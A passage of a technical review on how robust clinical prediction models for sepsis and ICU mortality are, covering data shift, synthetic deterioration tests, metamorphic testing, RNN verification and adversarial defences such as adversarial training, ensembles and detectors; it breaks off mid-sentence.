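Mismatched units are a simple source of error. A glucose level of 100 mg/dL is about 5.6 mmol/L, and a model that expects mg/dL would treat 5.6 as fatally low. Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, ran an LSTM on records from Boston and Amsterdam, but first had to convert units, discard records they couldn't convert and remove miscoded values. They did this once, on stored data, whereas a hospital would have to do it continuously.

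Late test results are a harder problem to fix. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, sells a sepsis model whose second version needs a blood count to give reliable scores in a patient's first hour. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed Epic's advice and ignored first-hour scores calculated without a blood count. At the University of Michigan, this excluded 30.1% of sepsis cases from the study, because the patients already met the criteria for sepsis within that hour.

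A model can also change the clinical practice it learned from. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes this problem with Sepsis Watch, whose alarms may lead staff to treat patients who never develop sepsis. When developers retrain the model on those patients' records, they can't easily tell whether the alarm was false or the treatment prevented sepsis.

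These models can also fail on patients who are rare in the training data. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on fairness audits, gives newborns as the clearest example, because their normal vital signs differ sharply from those of the adults most sepsis models learn from. A heart rate of 140, for instance, is normal for a newborn but worrying in a resting adult.

These changes are not targeted at a model's weak points, so each is less likely to flip a prediction than an attack of the same size, but they can be far larger. A unit error can move a value across its whole range, so it could still cause a failure in a network whose predictions hold under every change of up to 0.15 on Sun and colleagues' scale.

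### Synthetic patients with dangerous vital signs

Pias and colleagues trained seven kinds of model to predict death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care data. They used Harutyunyan and colleagues' MIMIC-III benchmark and, separately, 30,681 stays from eICU, a multi-hospital database. The models were a small LSTM with 7,569 parameters, a channel-wise LSTM with 153,025, a transformer, logistic regression and three methods based on decision trees.

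To make test cases, the researchers took data from survivors with healthy vital signs and changed one or more of those signs to dangerous values. This gave 177,507 cases for the mortality models: 126,950 with several altered vital signs, 42,500 with two, 7,075 with one, 970 with altered coma scores, and 12 built with the LSTM's gradients. A case counted as recognised if the model's predicted risk exceeded an alarm threshold, which was 0.22 in the single-vital tests.

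| Cases recognised | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign in a dangerous range | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several vital signs in a dangerous range | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| One vital sign getting worse (gradient method) | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Three vital signs getting worse (gradient method) | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The channel-wise LSTM estimated an average risk of 0.05 for patients who were breathing dangerously fast, and risks between 0.01 and 0.08 for body temperatures below 34 °C. The plain LSTM responded to both conditions and to systolic blood pressure that was too low or too high, but not to low blood oxygen, slow breathing, high temperature or abnormal glucose.

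Logistic regression could flag dangerous values at most at one end of each range, because its score moves in only one direction as a measurement rises. It can't rate both low and high blood pressure as dangerous.

Pias and colleagues varied one vital sign at a time and plotted the activation of the 16 units in the LSTM's last recurrent layer. Most units hardly reacted to glucose or diastolic pressure, but changed sharply at temperatures between 34 and 36 °C and at breathing rates around 40 per minute or higher. The average activation usually differed by 0.01 to 0.04 between normal and dangerous ranges, compared with 0.14 to 0.16 for low temperature and fast breathing. The researchers passed the outputs through a sigmoid function, which shrinks these differences by compressing the LSTM's range of −1 to 1 into 0.27 to 0.73. Even so, 0.04 is less than a tenth of the compressed range. If the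 units barely react to glucose, the output layer has little information for detecting dangerous levels, and a lower alarm threshold would mostly add false alarms.

Temperature had one of the lowest susceptibility scores in Sun and colleagues' attack, and here a similar network ignored dangerous fevers.

### Coma scores

The Glasgow Coma Scale adds up scores for eye opening (1 to 4), speech (1 to 5) and movement (1 to 6). A total of 15 means fully conscious, and 3 to 8 means severe injury. The channel-wise LSTM gave a risk near zero to 15 severe cases, including one with a total of 8. Its estimates for moderate injuries were also inconsistent:

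| Eyes | Speech | Movement | Total | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 | 0.58 |

The predicted risk is 58 times as high for the patient who moves better. The plain LSTM made a similar mistake, predicting a better chance of survival for a patient with a total of 7 than for one with a total of 9. Logistic regression did best here, predicting a risk of at least 0.3 for every severe case.

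Some of these patients could hardly exist, though. The patient with a total of 7 scored 1 for eyes, 1 for movement and 5 for speech, which describes someone who holds a sensible conversation while showing no eye or movement response. Pias and colleagues tested every combination that adds up to a given total, so the networks had probably seen few or no examples of the strangest ones. Still, a nurse could create such a record by entering one subscore wrongly, and a model shouldn't then classify the patient as safe.

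### Other models and rebalanced training data

A newer or larger model isn't reliably more responsive. The transformer responded more strongly than the LSTM to fast breathing, low temperature and high systolic pressure, but it still missed slow breathing and high temperature. Its estimates also fluctuated a lot when Pias and colleagues trained it on eICU. The random forest, which averages many decision trees, responded well to most vital signs on both databases but not to very fast breathing. XGBoost and AdaBoost, which also combine decision trees, hardly responded.

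Pias and colleagues also tried to correct for the small number of deaths in the training data. Their methods included SMOTE and AdaSyn, which create artificial death cases by interpolating between recorded ones, and reweighting, which makes errors on deaths count for more. None of these methods helped consistently. With SMOTE, the LSTM still predicted low risk for patients with critically high breathing rates, temperatures or systolic pressures, probably because interpolation produces few values more extreme than those already in the data.

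### How good are the labels?

Two doctors reviewed 18 of the 177,507 cases. Pias and colleagues inferred the other labels from normal ranges in the medical literature, counting a patient as a death if their vital signs stayed in a dangerous range.

Many real patients with such values survive because intensive care treats them. Pias and colleagues report that individual measurements had fairly similar distributions in patients who died and patients who survived. They think this is one reason the models learned so little about danger. It could also mean that one abnormal vital sign is weak evidence that a treated patient will die, in which case some of the low estimates were right. But the models only had to put the risk above 22%, when the average death rate was 13.2%.

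Treatment also affects what these models predict. When a patient breathes too slowly, staff can use a ventilator. A model trained on such records predicts what happens to patients who get that help, so its low risk estimate may be accurate but would be a bad reason to withhold the ventilator.

The cases are also less varied than one might expect from their number, because all but the 12 gradient cases come from five patients' records. Some cases in the study's separate tests of breast cancer models are absurd, with tumours up to 986 mm across.

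The most convincing result comes from comparing each altered record with its original, which requires no labels. Heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, glucose and both blood pressures were all raised to critically high levels, a change that is unlikely to make any patient safer. The channel-wise LSTM raised its risk estimate in more than 90% of cases, but the plain LSTM did so in only two thirds, and logistic regression lowered its estimate every time.

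The abstract gives the 66% figure without a breakdown. The nearest figure in the results is an average recognition rate of 36.5%, or 63.5% missed. That is the unweighted average of the six percentages in the table above, so it gives 7,075 single-vital cases as much weight as the far larger multi-vital set. Virginia Tech's press release, *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations*, says that 66% of critical injuries in hospitals would go unnoticed if the models were in use. The study can't support that claim, because its patients are synthetic and because nurses and bedside monitors would notice 48 hours of dangerously fast breathing whatever the model predicted.

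### The same gradient, but a different failure

The 12 gradient cases resemble an attack in that the researcher starts from a record that the model correctly classifies as a survivor's and follows the gradient towards a higher loss. The model fails an attack if its prediction flips, because the patient's true condition is supposed to stay the same. In the gradient cases, the patient is supposed to become critically ill, so the model fails if its prediction doesn't flip.

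Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define both failures formally. Let $O(x)$ be the true label of record $x$, and let $x'$ lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{too sensitive:}\quad & f(x')\ne f(x)\ \text{ although }\ O(x')=O(x)\\
\text{too invariant:}\quad & f(x')=f(x)\ \text{ although }\ O(x')\ne O(x)
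\end{aligned}
$$

(Their definition of excessive sensitivity leaves out $O$ and simply assumes that small changes preserve the label.)

The gradient is an odd tool for finding excessive invariance, because it points towards the changes the model responds to most. The 12 cases followed the plain LSTM's gradient, so they were probably easier for that network than other kinds of deterioration would have been. That network detected 8, more than either of the other two models, but with average risks of only 0.22 or 0.23, right at the threshold. To find such invariance, a tester should look for changes that clearly harm the patient but where the model's gradient is near zero.

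### Why a model needs both stability and responsiveness

For example, a patient breathes 16 times a minute and has a predicted risk of 0.05. Nurses' counts are sometimes off by 2, and the prediction shouldn't jump because of that. But if the breathing rate alone climbs to 40, the predicted risk should pass the alarm threshold of 0.22.

A common way to enforce stability is a Lipschitz bound, which limits how steeply the prediction $f$ can change with the rate $r$:

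$$|f(r)-f(r')|\le K\,|r-r'|.$$

The choice of $K$ decides what the model is able to do:

| $K$ (risk per breath/min) | Largest effect of a counting error of 2 | Highest possible risk at 40 breaths/min |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 1 |

With $K=0.005$ the model is very stable, but it can never raise the alarm for this patient, even at 40 breaths a minute. With $K=0.1$, one miscount could raise the predicted risk to 0.25 and cause a false alarm. The middle value allows both stability and a proper response. It doesn't guarantee the response, because a model that always predicts 0.05 also satisfies the bound. Pias and colleagues similarly warn that optimising this kind of robustness may make clinical models even less sensitive to changes in a patient's condition.

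Training for stability can cause the same problem. Using adversarial training to hold predictions steady against every change of up to 0.15 on Sun and colleagues' scale would train the network to ignore some rises in creatinine that are large enough to signal acute kidney injury.

Tramèr and colleagues measured this effect on images of handwritten digits. One classifier had a proof that it would label 87% of the test images correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then altered images within that limit so that people saw a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of these images when a program had made the changes, but on only 12% when a person had made them by hand. The proof was valid, but it covered changes that should have altered the answer. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on a clinical LSTM, where it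 would be harder to agree on the right answer.

Some sepsis models are already trained to give stable predictions. *CSRA* (Guo, Chang and colleagues, 2026) creates altered copies of patients' records and penalises the model when its predictions for a copy and the original differ. This method reduced the mean squared error of forecasts by 10.2%. But the penalty can do harm if the alterations change something clinically important. For example, if a copy turns a flat lactate curve into a rising one, the model learns that rising lactate doesn't matter. *CSRA* limits the size of the alterations to keep the copies plausible, but a plausible copy can still describe a sicker patient than the original does.

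A model can be stable under random noise and still respond correctly to a clinically important change. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) tested two transformers that recommend doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Adding random noise to creatinine moved MedDT's recommendations almost three times as much as HCT-RL's. Raising lactate should lead to more treatment, and HCT-RL increased treatment by about 10%, while MedDT cut it by about 15% at moderate to high lactate levels.

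MedDT had looked much better on the usual measure, matching doctors' past doses with a mean squared error of 0.0098 against 0.0742. Ren and Liao think it learned from dying patients, whose lactate is often high when doctors stop treatment and move to comfort care. That's plausible, but Ren and Liao couldn't check it directly because the records don't label such decisions.

### Tests that state the expected direction

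Metamorphic testing turns such expectations into rules. The tester doesn't need to know a patient's true risk, only how it should change when the record changes. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, propose 12 rules for intensive-care models. If $\phi$ is a change that makes a patient sicker, such as raising lactate above 4 mmol/L, the predicted risk should satisfy

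$$f(\phi(x))\ge f(x)-0.01.$$

Other rules require stability. For example, changing the recorded type of intensive-care unit should move the predicted risk by less than 0.05. So a single set of rules can test for both failures. *DeVisE* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models that predict patient deaths using altered vital signs.

Wu and colleagues have tested their rules on three models simpler than LSTMs in a pilot with 303 heart patients, but not yet on LSTMs. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.871, yet it broke the rule for ST depression, a warning sign on a heart tracing, in 86.9% of test cases. They conclude that the model learned something medically wrong.

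A simpler explanation may be that the labels were reversed. The paper reports that 54.5% of the patients had heart disease, but the figure in the original data set is 46%, and a popular copy has the labels reversed. If the models were trained on that copy, they were predicting the absence of heart disease. The rules would then have exposed a serious data error that the AUC could not, because a model trained and tested on reversed labels can rank patients just as well.

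Their test with a deliberate fault is less informative. They reversed the sign of every blood pressure value, retrained the models and found that the AUC hardly changed. But a retrained logistic regression learns the opposite weight and makes the same predictions, so the reversal caused no failure that the AUC should have reflected.

### Predictions that jump from minute to minute

A model that updates its estimate throughout a stay can also be unstable over time. Keoliya, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, measure this by comparing predictions made at most ten minutes apart. Write $p(t)$ for the risk the model predicts at time $t$ from the record so far, and suppose there are $n$ such pairs of times, $s_i$ and $t_i$. The score is the average rate at which the risk changes between them:

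$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|p(t_i)-p(s_i)|}{|t_i-s_i|}.$$

A rise in risk from 0.20 to 0.35 over six minutes contributes 1.5 per hour. They also count flips, the times the risk crosses the alarm threshold in either direction.

Some of the most accurate models were among the least stable. In predicting death in hospital, the language model Qwen3-32B had the best AUC, at 0.861, but its instability score of 0.30 was more than nine times the next highest. A version of GPT-2 that first forecasts the patient's next measurements had an instability score of 0.0001 and the worst AUC, at 0.711. The trade-off was milder for predicting dangerously high potassium. The forecasting version's prediction flipped 0.31 times per patient, compared with 1.71 for ordinary GPT-2, and its AUC was only slightly lower (0.784 against 0.812).

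A model can get a good stability score by ignoring its input. One that always predicts 0.05 gets a perfect score of zero. The random forest looked fairly stable on the mortality task, but its F1 score was zero, meaning that at the standard threshold it correctly flagged essentially none of the patients who died. Keoliya and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores real changes in a patient's condition, so it penalizes a justified jump in the prediction after a sudden collapse as much as a jump caused by noise. They did not test an LSTM. The most similar model they tested was Mamba, which also carries a state from step to step. It was more stable than GPT-2 on some tasks and less stable on others.

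One improvement would be to count only the jumps in the prediction that occur when no new measurement has changed by more than its usual error. The synthetic patients could then cover the opposite case, where the measurements have clearly changed and the prediction should change too.

### Other hospitals and later years

A model can also lose accuracy when a different hospital uses it. Zheng (2025) tested TBAL, apparently a time-aware LSTM, on MIMIC-IV and eICU. Its AUC for predicting death was 0.936 and 0.919 when it was trained and tested on the same database, but 0.813 and 0.761 when it was trained on one and tested on the other. The share of patient pairs it ranked wrongly more than doubled. This can happen even when every measurement is correct, because hospitals differ in their patients, their treatments and how often they test.

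How the data are prepared for such a comparison also affects the result. Tan and colleagues rescaled each measurement by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, using separate values for Boston and Amsterdam. If the average creatinine were 1.2 mg/dL in one hospital and 2.0 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1.0 in both, a patient with 2.2 would enter the network as 1.0 at the first hospital and 0.2 at the second. This correction is sensible if the averages differ because of laboratory equipment, but if the second hospital has sicker patients, it makes a damaged kidney look nearly normal.

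The best-documented case of variation between hospitals is Epic's sepsis model, which isn't recurrent (the original version is a penalised logistic regression). *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study of 38,455 hospitalisations, measured an AUC of 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. Part of that gap came from different definitions of sepsis, since Epic had relied on billing codes, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that later studies put the AUC anywhere from 0.47 to 0.83. The model also did worse at the hospitals that most need a warning system. In a comparison of nine hospitals, it performed worse where patients had more sepsis, cancer and other illnesses, according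 to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

The second version uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, better than the original at every site. Performance differed between sites even though each system had tuned the model on its own past patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alarm threshold of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more cases.

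Similar changes happen over time within one hospital, so some researchers also test on later patients. *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* tested MGP-RNN, a recurrent network, on a later group of emergency patients. But once a model is in use, its alarms can influence the outcomes used to judge it. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis partly by orders for antibiotics and cultures, which an alarm may prompt, so the model could look more accurate because doctors acted on its alarms. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch to the new version, which is reassuring, but all four health systems had already been using alarms from the old one.

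## Can robustness be proved, or gained by training?

Robustness can be both proved and gained by training, but only to a limited extent so far. Verifiers can prove that small recurrent networks keep their predictions under small changes to the input. The largest LSTM that Lin and Hong (2026) tried to verify in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* has 32 units and reads 7 steps, while the one that Sun and colleagues attacked has 128 units and reads 48 hours of data. Training on attacked examples makes classifiers of heart tracings more robust, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered tracings by half a percentage point on one data set and 22 points on another. Detectors can catch most altered records, at least when the attacker isn't trying to evade them.

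### What a proof has to cover

The property to prove is local robustness, which means that the network gives every allowed version of a record $x$ the same label as $x$. The allowed versions can be any set $S(x)$. In the first section, they were all the records within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

With two labels, this means that the current label's score must be higher than the other's everywhere in $S(x)$. Finding the smallest lead exactly is usually too slow, so a verifier computes a lower bound on it. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. If it isn't, either the record is fragile or the bound is too loose, and the result doesn't show which.

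The robustness of a prediction from medical records depends heavily on which changes $S(x)$ allows. Model B from the lactate example has the score $z=10a-9b-0.5$, which is 0.1 for a patient with $a=b=0.6$. If both entries can move separately by up to 0.01, the score can fall to −0.09, which flips the prediction. If $b$ is always a copy of $a$, the same limit keeps the score from falling below 0.09, so the prediction can't flip.

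Verifiers commonly let every entry vary separately. For a patient with five sodium tests, they let 48 sodium values vary, although only five came from a laboratory. A developer could instead let only the five results vary and recompute the rest. Filling gaps with an average is a linear operation, so the developer could add it as a layer in front of the network and verify the two as a single network.

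### How bounds pass through the network

Interval propagation is the simplest way to get a bound. The verifier replaces each number with its lowest and highest possible values and carries both through the network hour by hour. Suppose each measurement can move by up to $\varepsilon$, and the entries of the previous hidden state by up to $r_{t-1}$. In the simple RNN from the first section, the input to tanh can then move by up to

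$$\rho_t=|W|\,\varepsilon\mathbf{1}+|U|\,r_{t-1},$$

where the bars mean the absolute value of every weight and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. Since tanh always rises with its input, applying it to both ends gives the interval for the new hidden state.

The resulting intervals always contain the true values, but they can be far too wide because they ignore how the values depend on each other. Suppose two hidden units both equal $\tanh(x)$, with $x$ between 0.4 and 0.6, so each lies between 0.380 and 0.537. Their difference is always 0, but the intervals allow one unit to be at its highest while the other is at its lowest, so the computed difference runs from −0.157 to 0.157. If the network's score is $3(h_1-h_2)+0.4$, its true value is 0.4 whatever $x$ is. The computed interval for the score runs from −0.07 to 0.87, so the proof fails even though no $x$ in this range changes the score.

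Recurrence makes this worse, because the excess width at one hour enters the calculation for the next. If every step widened the intervals by 20%, a width of 0.01 would exceed 1 after 26 hours. A hidden unit's range is 2, so by then the bound would be of little use.

A better method keeps the bounds as functions of the input. It encloses tanh between two straight lines from 0.4 to 0.6. The line joining the curve's endpoints lies below it, and the tangent at 0.5 lies above it. The two lines are never more than 0.004 apart, and both units use the same pair, so the computed range for the difference between their outputs shrinks from ±0.157 to less than ±0.004. The score then stays above 0.38, so the proof succeeds.

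Straight lines fit less well when the interval includes zero, because tanh curves upwards below zero and downwards above it. Lin and Hong therefore split such an interval in two and bound each half separately. In their worked example, the correct label's score is at least 0.18 and the highest rival score is at most 0.21, so the first bounds don't prove robustness. After they split one unit's range, the bounds are 0.23 against 0.19 in one half and 0.27 against 0.17 in the other. Every possible input falls into one of the halves, so the two results together prove robustness.

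Each split can double the number of cases, so Lin and Hong choose splits carefully. They estimate how much each hidden unit contributes to the correct label's score and consider only the top five. They handle earlier time steps first because a tighter bound there improves all the later bounds.

### Why LSTMs are harder to verify

The gates of an LSTM multiply two uncertain quantities, which a simple RNN never does. Suppose a forget gate lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and the old memory between −1 and 1. At the middle of both ranges, the product is 0.7 × 0 = 0. The product forms a saddle-shaped surface, so any plane that stays above it across these ranges must be at least 0.2 too high at this point, and any plane that stays below it must be at least 0.2 too low. Linear bounds therefore leave a gap of at least 0.4 at the centre, even before the verifier accounts for the curves of the gates.

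Each LSTM unit computes three such products per step: the forget gate with the old memory, the input gate with the candidate, and the output gate with the squashed memory. For 128 units and 48 hourly steps, that makes 18,432 products. An error in an early product affects the memory and, through the hidden state, every gate at the next hour.

### From POPQORN to abstraction refinement

Research groups have approached recurrent networks in several ways:

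- RNSVerify, an early tool, unrolls the network into a long ordinary one and passes it to an optimisation solver. The cost rises steeply with the number of steps.
- POPQORN (2019) carries linear bounds through the recurrent steps. Lin and Hong build on it.
- RnnVerify (2020) avoids unrolling. It infers an invariant, a condition that holds at every step, and uses it to replace the recurrent network with an ordinary one that covers all its behaviour.
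- Prover (2020) encloses the possible states in polyhedra and uses gradients to tighten them.
- Cert-RNN (2021) also carries sets of possible values through the recurrent cells.
- Star sets describe the possible states as a centre plus a weighted sum of directions, with linear limits on the weights. Pal and Johnson (2023), in *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers*, extended them from simple RNNs to LSTMs.

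Pal and Johnson also distinguish four kinds of change, which would suit hospital data well. A change can affect one feature at one time, one feature at all times, all features at one time, or all features at all times. A misread heart rate is the first kind. A wrong sodium result that software averages into the empty cells is close to the second.

Lin and Hong's experiments show roughly what is feasible in 2026. They tested simple RNNs of 16 to 128 units on images cut into 8 to 32 steps and on pen strokes of 30 to 45 steps. They tested LSTMs on handwritten digits, at much smaller sizes. They took the first 50 samples of each data set and raised the allowed change at each step from 0.005 to at most 0.1 in straight-line distance. They tried splitting when the basic bounds first failed.

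The table shows how often splitting rescued the proof for LSTMs, out of the number of images on which the basic bounds had failed:

| Steps | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units | 32 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 44 | 22 of 40 | 23 of 27 | 14 of 16 |
| 2 | 19 of 50 | 38 of 49 | 32 of 43 | 23 of 34 |
| 4 | 24 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| 7 | 11 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

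These numbers measure improvement over the basic method, not the share of images for which the network is robust. The allowed change rises in steps of 0.001, so a rescued proof may extend the proven range by only that much. Lin and Hong also didn't check whether the predictions were right, and a proof that a wrong prediction is stable is of little use to a patient. They ran at most 31 splits per configuration and didn't repeat the experiments with retrained networks.

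Measured by units times steps, the LSTM of Sun and colleagues is about 27 times as large as the biggest one in the table (6,144 against 224). This is far outside the tested range, although having two labels instead of the digits' ten makes the task a little easier. The simple RNNs come much closer in size, with 128 units and 45 steps. For these, splitting rescued 6 of 50 proofs for networks with ReLU, an activation that sets negative values to zero, and 1 of 50 for networks with tanh. An LSTM of nearly clinical size will probably be even harder to prove robust than these simple RNNs.

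For more than half of the survivors that the 2018 mortality model classified correctly, no verifier could prove the model robust to changes of up to 0.15, because the attack already found a counterexample for each of them.

A developer who wanted some proof today could verify only the end of the record. The plain LSTM in the study of synthetic patients has just 16 units in its last recurrent layer, so the main obstacle would be the 48 time steps. The developer could hold the record fixed up to hour 41 and allow changes only in the last seven hours. The network's state at hour 41 would then be known exactly, and the verifier would have to bound only seven steps. The proof would cover the hours that attacks change most, but not an earlier error. Missing values would also have to be filled by carrying earlier values forward, because filling them with an average would spread a late change back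 over the whole stay.

The experiments by Lin and Hong and by Pal and Johnson used images, pen strokes and audio, so they don't show how tight the bounds would be on patients' records. Hourly records repeat many values, which could make separate intervals especially wasteful.

### Statistical guarantees from a simpler model

If the network is too complicated to verify, one option is to verify a simpler model that imitates it. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use register automata in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*. These move between a few states as they read a sequence, and store a few earlier values in registers to compare with later ones. With one register, for instance, an automaton could check whether each lactate result is higher than the last.

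The method needs only the network's answers:

1. Search for a small automaton that gives the same labels as the network on a set of examples.
2. Compare the two on fresh examples.
3. Where they agree, compute exactly whether a nearby sequence would flip the automaton's label.
4. Give any such sequence to the network. If the network flips too, this is a genuine counterexample. If not, add the sequence to the examples and search again.

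Each comparison in the experiments used 600 fresh examples, from the formula $\lceil\ln(1/0.05)/(2\times0.05^2)\rceil$, and accepted the automaton if it disagreed with the network on at most 30 of them. For a single round, an accepted automaton agrees with the network on at least 90% of sequences from the same source, with 95% confidence. If none of the 600 examples is one where the two agree but the automaton is unstable, then such sequences make up at most $1-0.05^{1/600}$, or about 0.5%, of those from the source, again with 95% confidence.

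Hong and colleagues point out that the stability guarantee applies to the automaton. The network's output may still change at a nearby sequence where the automaton's doesn't. The procedure can also accept in any of up to ten rounds, which at these settings lowers the guaranteed confidence in the 90% agreement to 50%. About 460 more examples per round would restore the confidence, which takes little time if the network runs quickly.

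So a developer gets a readable summary of most of the network's behaviour, plus any real counterexamples found during the process. Of 190 runs on LSTMs and transformers, 142 produced a real counterexample, 38 ended with an accepted automaton and 10 were inconclusive. The conclusive runs took a median of about three minutes.

Unlike most neural verifiers, this method can also consider sequences of a different length. One of its distance measures, dynamic time warping, lets a value repeat without adding distance, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 2, 3 are at distance zero. All 38 runs with this measure found a counterexample, and 26 of the counterexamples were at distance zero. Some of the changed predictions were correct, though, because one of the test patterns is "strictly increasing" and repeating a value breaks it. The measure would make more sense for a patient whose heart rate stays the same for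 an extra hour, which should hardly change the risk of death.

Applying the method to intensive care would take further work. The test sequences have one number per step, but the mortality model takes 19, and learning the automaton already took 92% of the running time.

### Defences tested on clinical sequences

A proof doesn't make a fragile network more robust, so developers need to train it differently or check its inputs. Switching to a transformer isn't a reliable alternative, since the MedAttacker results are mixed on whether transformers are more robust.

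Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, tested adversarial training and ensembles on electrocardiograms. Wang and colleagues built RADAR to detect altered records. Watson and Al Moubayed also developed a detector, as did Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) in *ROAST*. Razmi, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation Attacks and Defenses on Predictive Models using Electronic Health Records*, tried to remove the alterations.

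| Defence | Data | Gain | Cost on unaltered data | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | ECGs, one channel | Accuracy under attack from 3% to 53% | 0.5 points of accuracy | Yes |
| Adversarial training | ECGs, 12 channels | Accuracy under attack from 13% to 22% | 22 points of accuracy | Yes |
| Ensemble of deliberately different networks | The same ECGs | More wrong predictions flagged as uncertain | No loss of accuracy | Yes, by attacking all networks at once |
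| RADAR | MIMIC-III, 19 measurements | Over 90% of altered records detected | About 5% of clean records flagged | Partly |
| Detector based on feature contributions | Records from MIMIC-III and a Chinese data set | 77% and 81% of records sorted correctly | False alarms not reported separately | No |
| ROAST | Glucose, mortality and sepsis data | Detection rate up by 16.2% (black-box) and 3.9% (white-box), in relative terms | Lower precision for one of three detectors | No |
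| Denoising | MIMIC-III, 19 measurements | Explanations closer to the originals | Not reported | No |

### Adversarial training and ensembles

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network during training and adjusts the weights so that the network gives each altered example its original label. Repeating this many times lowers the worst-case loss described in the first section instead of the average loss. The method is slow because every training step includes an attack.

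Wiedeman and Wang trained a group of networks normally and then continued with adversarial training. On their first data set, which has single-channel recordings in four classes, the adversarial training barely reduced accuracy on unaltered recordings. On the second, which has 12 channels and nine classes, that accuracy fell from 80.28% to 58.37%. They attribute the drop to the networks' limited capacity. In their explanation, a network of the same size with more input to protect has to give up features that are useful but easy to disturb.

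Whether that price is worth paying depends on how common attacks are. At the medium attack strength in the table, the adversarially trained group gets more recordings right on the first data set if about 1% or more are attacked. On the second, attackers would have to alter about 73% of all recordings before it came out ahead. No hospital faces anything like that, so on accuracy alone the ordinary networks would be the better choice there. (For this group the published results of two different attacks on the second data set are identical to two decimals, so one set may be a copying error.)

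Adversarial training also fails against stronger attacks. On the first data set, doubling the attack strength reduced the trained group's accuracy from 53% to under 10%. Neither data set resembles a table of laboratory values. Razmi and colleagues list adversarial training as future work for models of health records, but it could also make these models less responsive to real deterioration in a patient.

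Ensembles offer a different kind of protection. Several networks classify the same recording, and the system averages their predictions. Wiedeman and Wang measure how much the networks disagree by subtracting their average individual uncertainty from the uncertainty of the averaged prediction. If one network gives atrial fibrillation a 90% chance and another gives it 10%, the result is about 0.37. If both give it 50%, the result is zero because their predictions match, even though both are uncertain.

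Networks trained on the same task tend to learn the same weaknesses, so one attack may fool them all. To prevent this, Wiedeman and Wang added a training penalty when one network's internal features could predict another's, and trained different networks on different frequency bands of the signal. The penalty added about ten minutes to almost six hours of training per network.

Under the medium attack on the first data set, this ensemble was right only 5.6% of the time, hardly better than the 2.8% of an ordinary ensemble. But averaged over all possible alarm thresholds, it marked 68% of its wrong predictions as uncertain, compared with 16% for the ordinary ensemble. A hospital could send the cases marked uncertain to a doctor, provided there aren't too many. An attacker who knows about this rule could look for a change that makes all the networks agree on the same wrong answer.

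The penalty could fairly easily be applied to an LSTM for hourly records. Splitting by frequency is less suitable, because a laboratory value measured twice a day has almost no fast variation to separate.

### Detectors and attackers who know about them

RADAR compresses and rebuilds each record with an autoencoder. Wang and colleagues trained it only on clean records, so it should rebuild ordinary records well and altered ones badly. RADAR raises an alarm if any of three scores is too high:

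- the distance between the record and its rebuilt version
- the difference between the mortality model's predictions for the two versions
- the model's uncertainty about the rebuilt version.

The third score contributes most. This makes sense for an attack that stops just after the label flips, because rebuilding the record partly undoes the attack and leaves the prediction close to the boundary.

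Wang and colleagues set the thresholds so that 95% of clean records pass. If the 95% applies to each score separately, up to 15% of clean records could fail at least one. Even if only 5% failed, most alarms would be false, as with Watson and Al Moubayed's detector. With one altered record in 1,000, about one alarm in 56 would be correct.

The reported gain in accuracy relies on a risky rule that reverses the mortality prediction whenever RADAR flags a record, which is possible because there are only two labels. Wang and colleagues report no loss of accuracy on clean records, so the model must have been wrong on at least half of the clean records that RADAR flagged. But an attacker could exploit the rule by making a record just odd enough to trigger the alarm without changing the model's correct prediction, which the system would then reverse. Sending flagged records to a doctor instead would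 avoid this.

Their attacker did adapt to some extent, since the term that rewards closeness to the original record also made altered records harder for RADAR to detect. The attack didn't use RADAR's own scores, however. An attacker who has the detector can add its score $s$ and threshold $\tau$ to the objective from the 2018 attack, with $\kappa$ set to 0:

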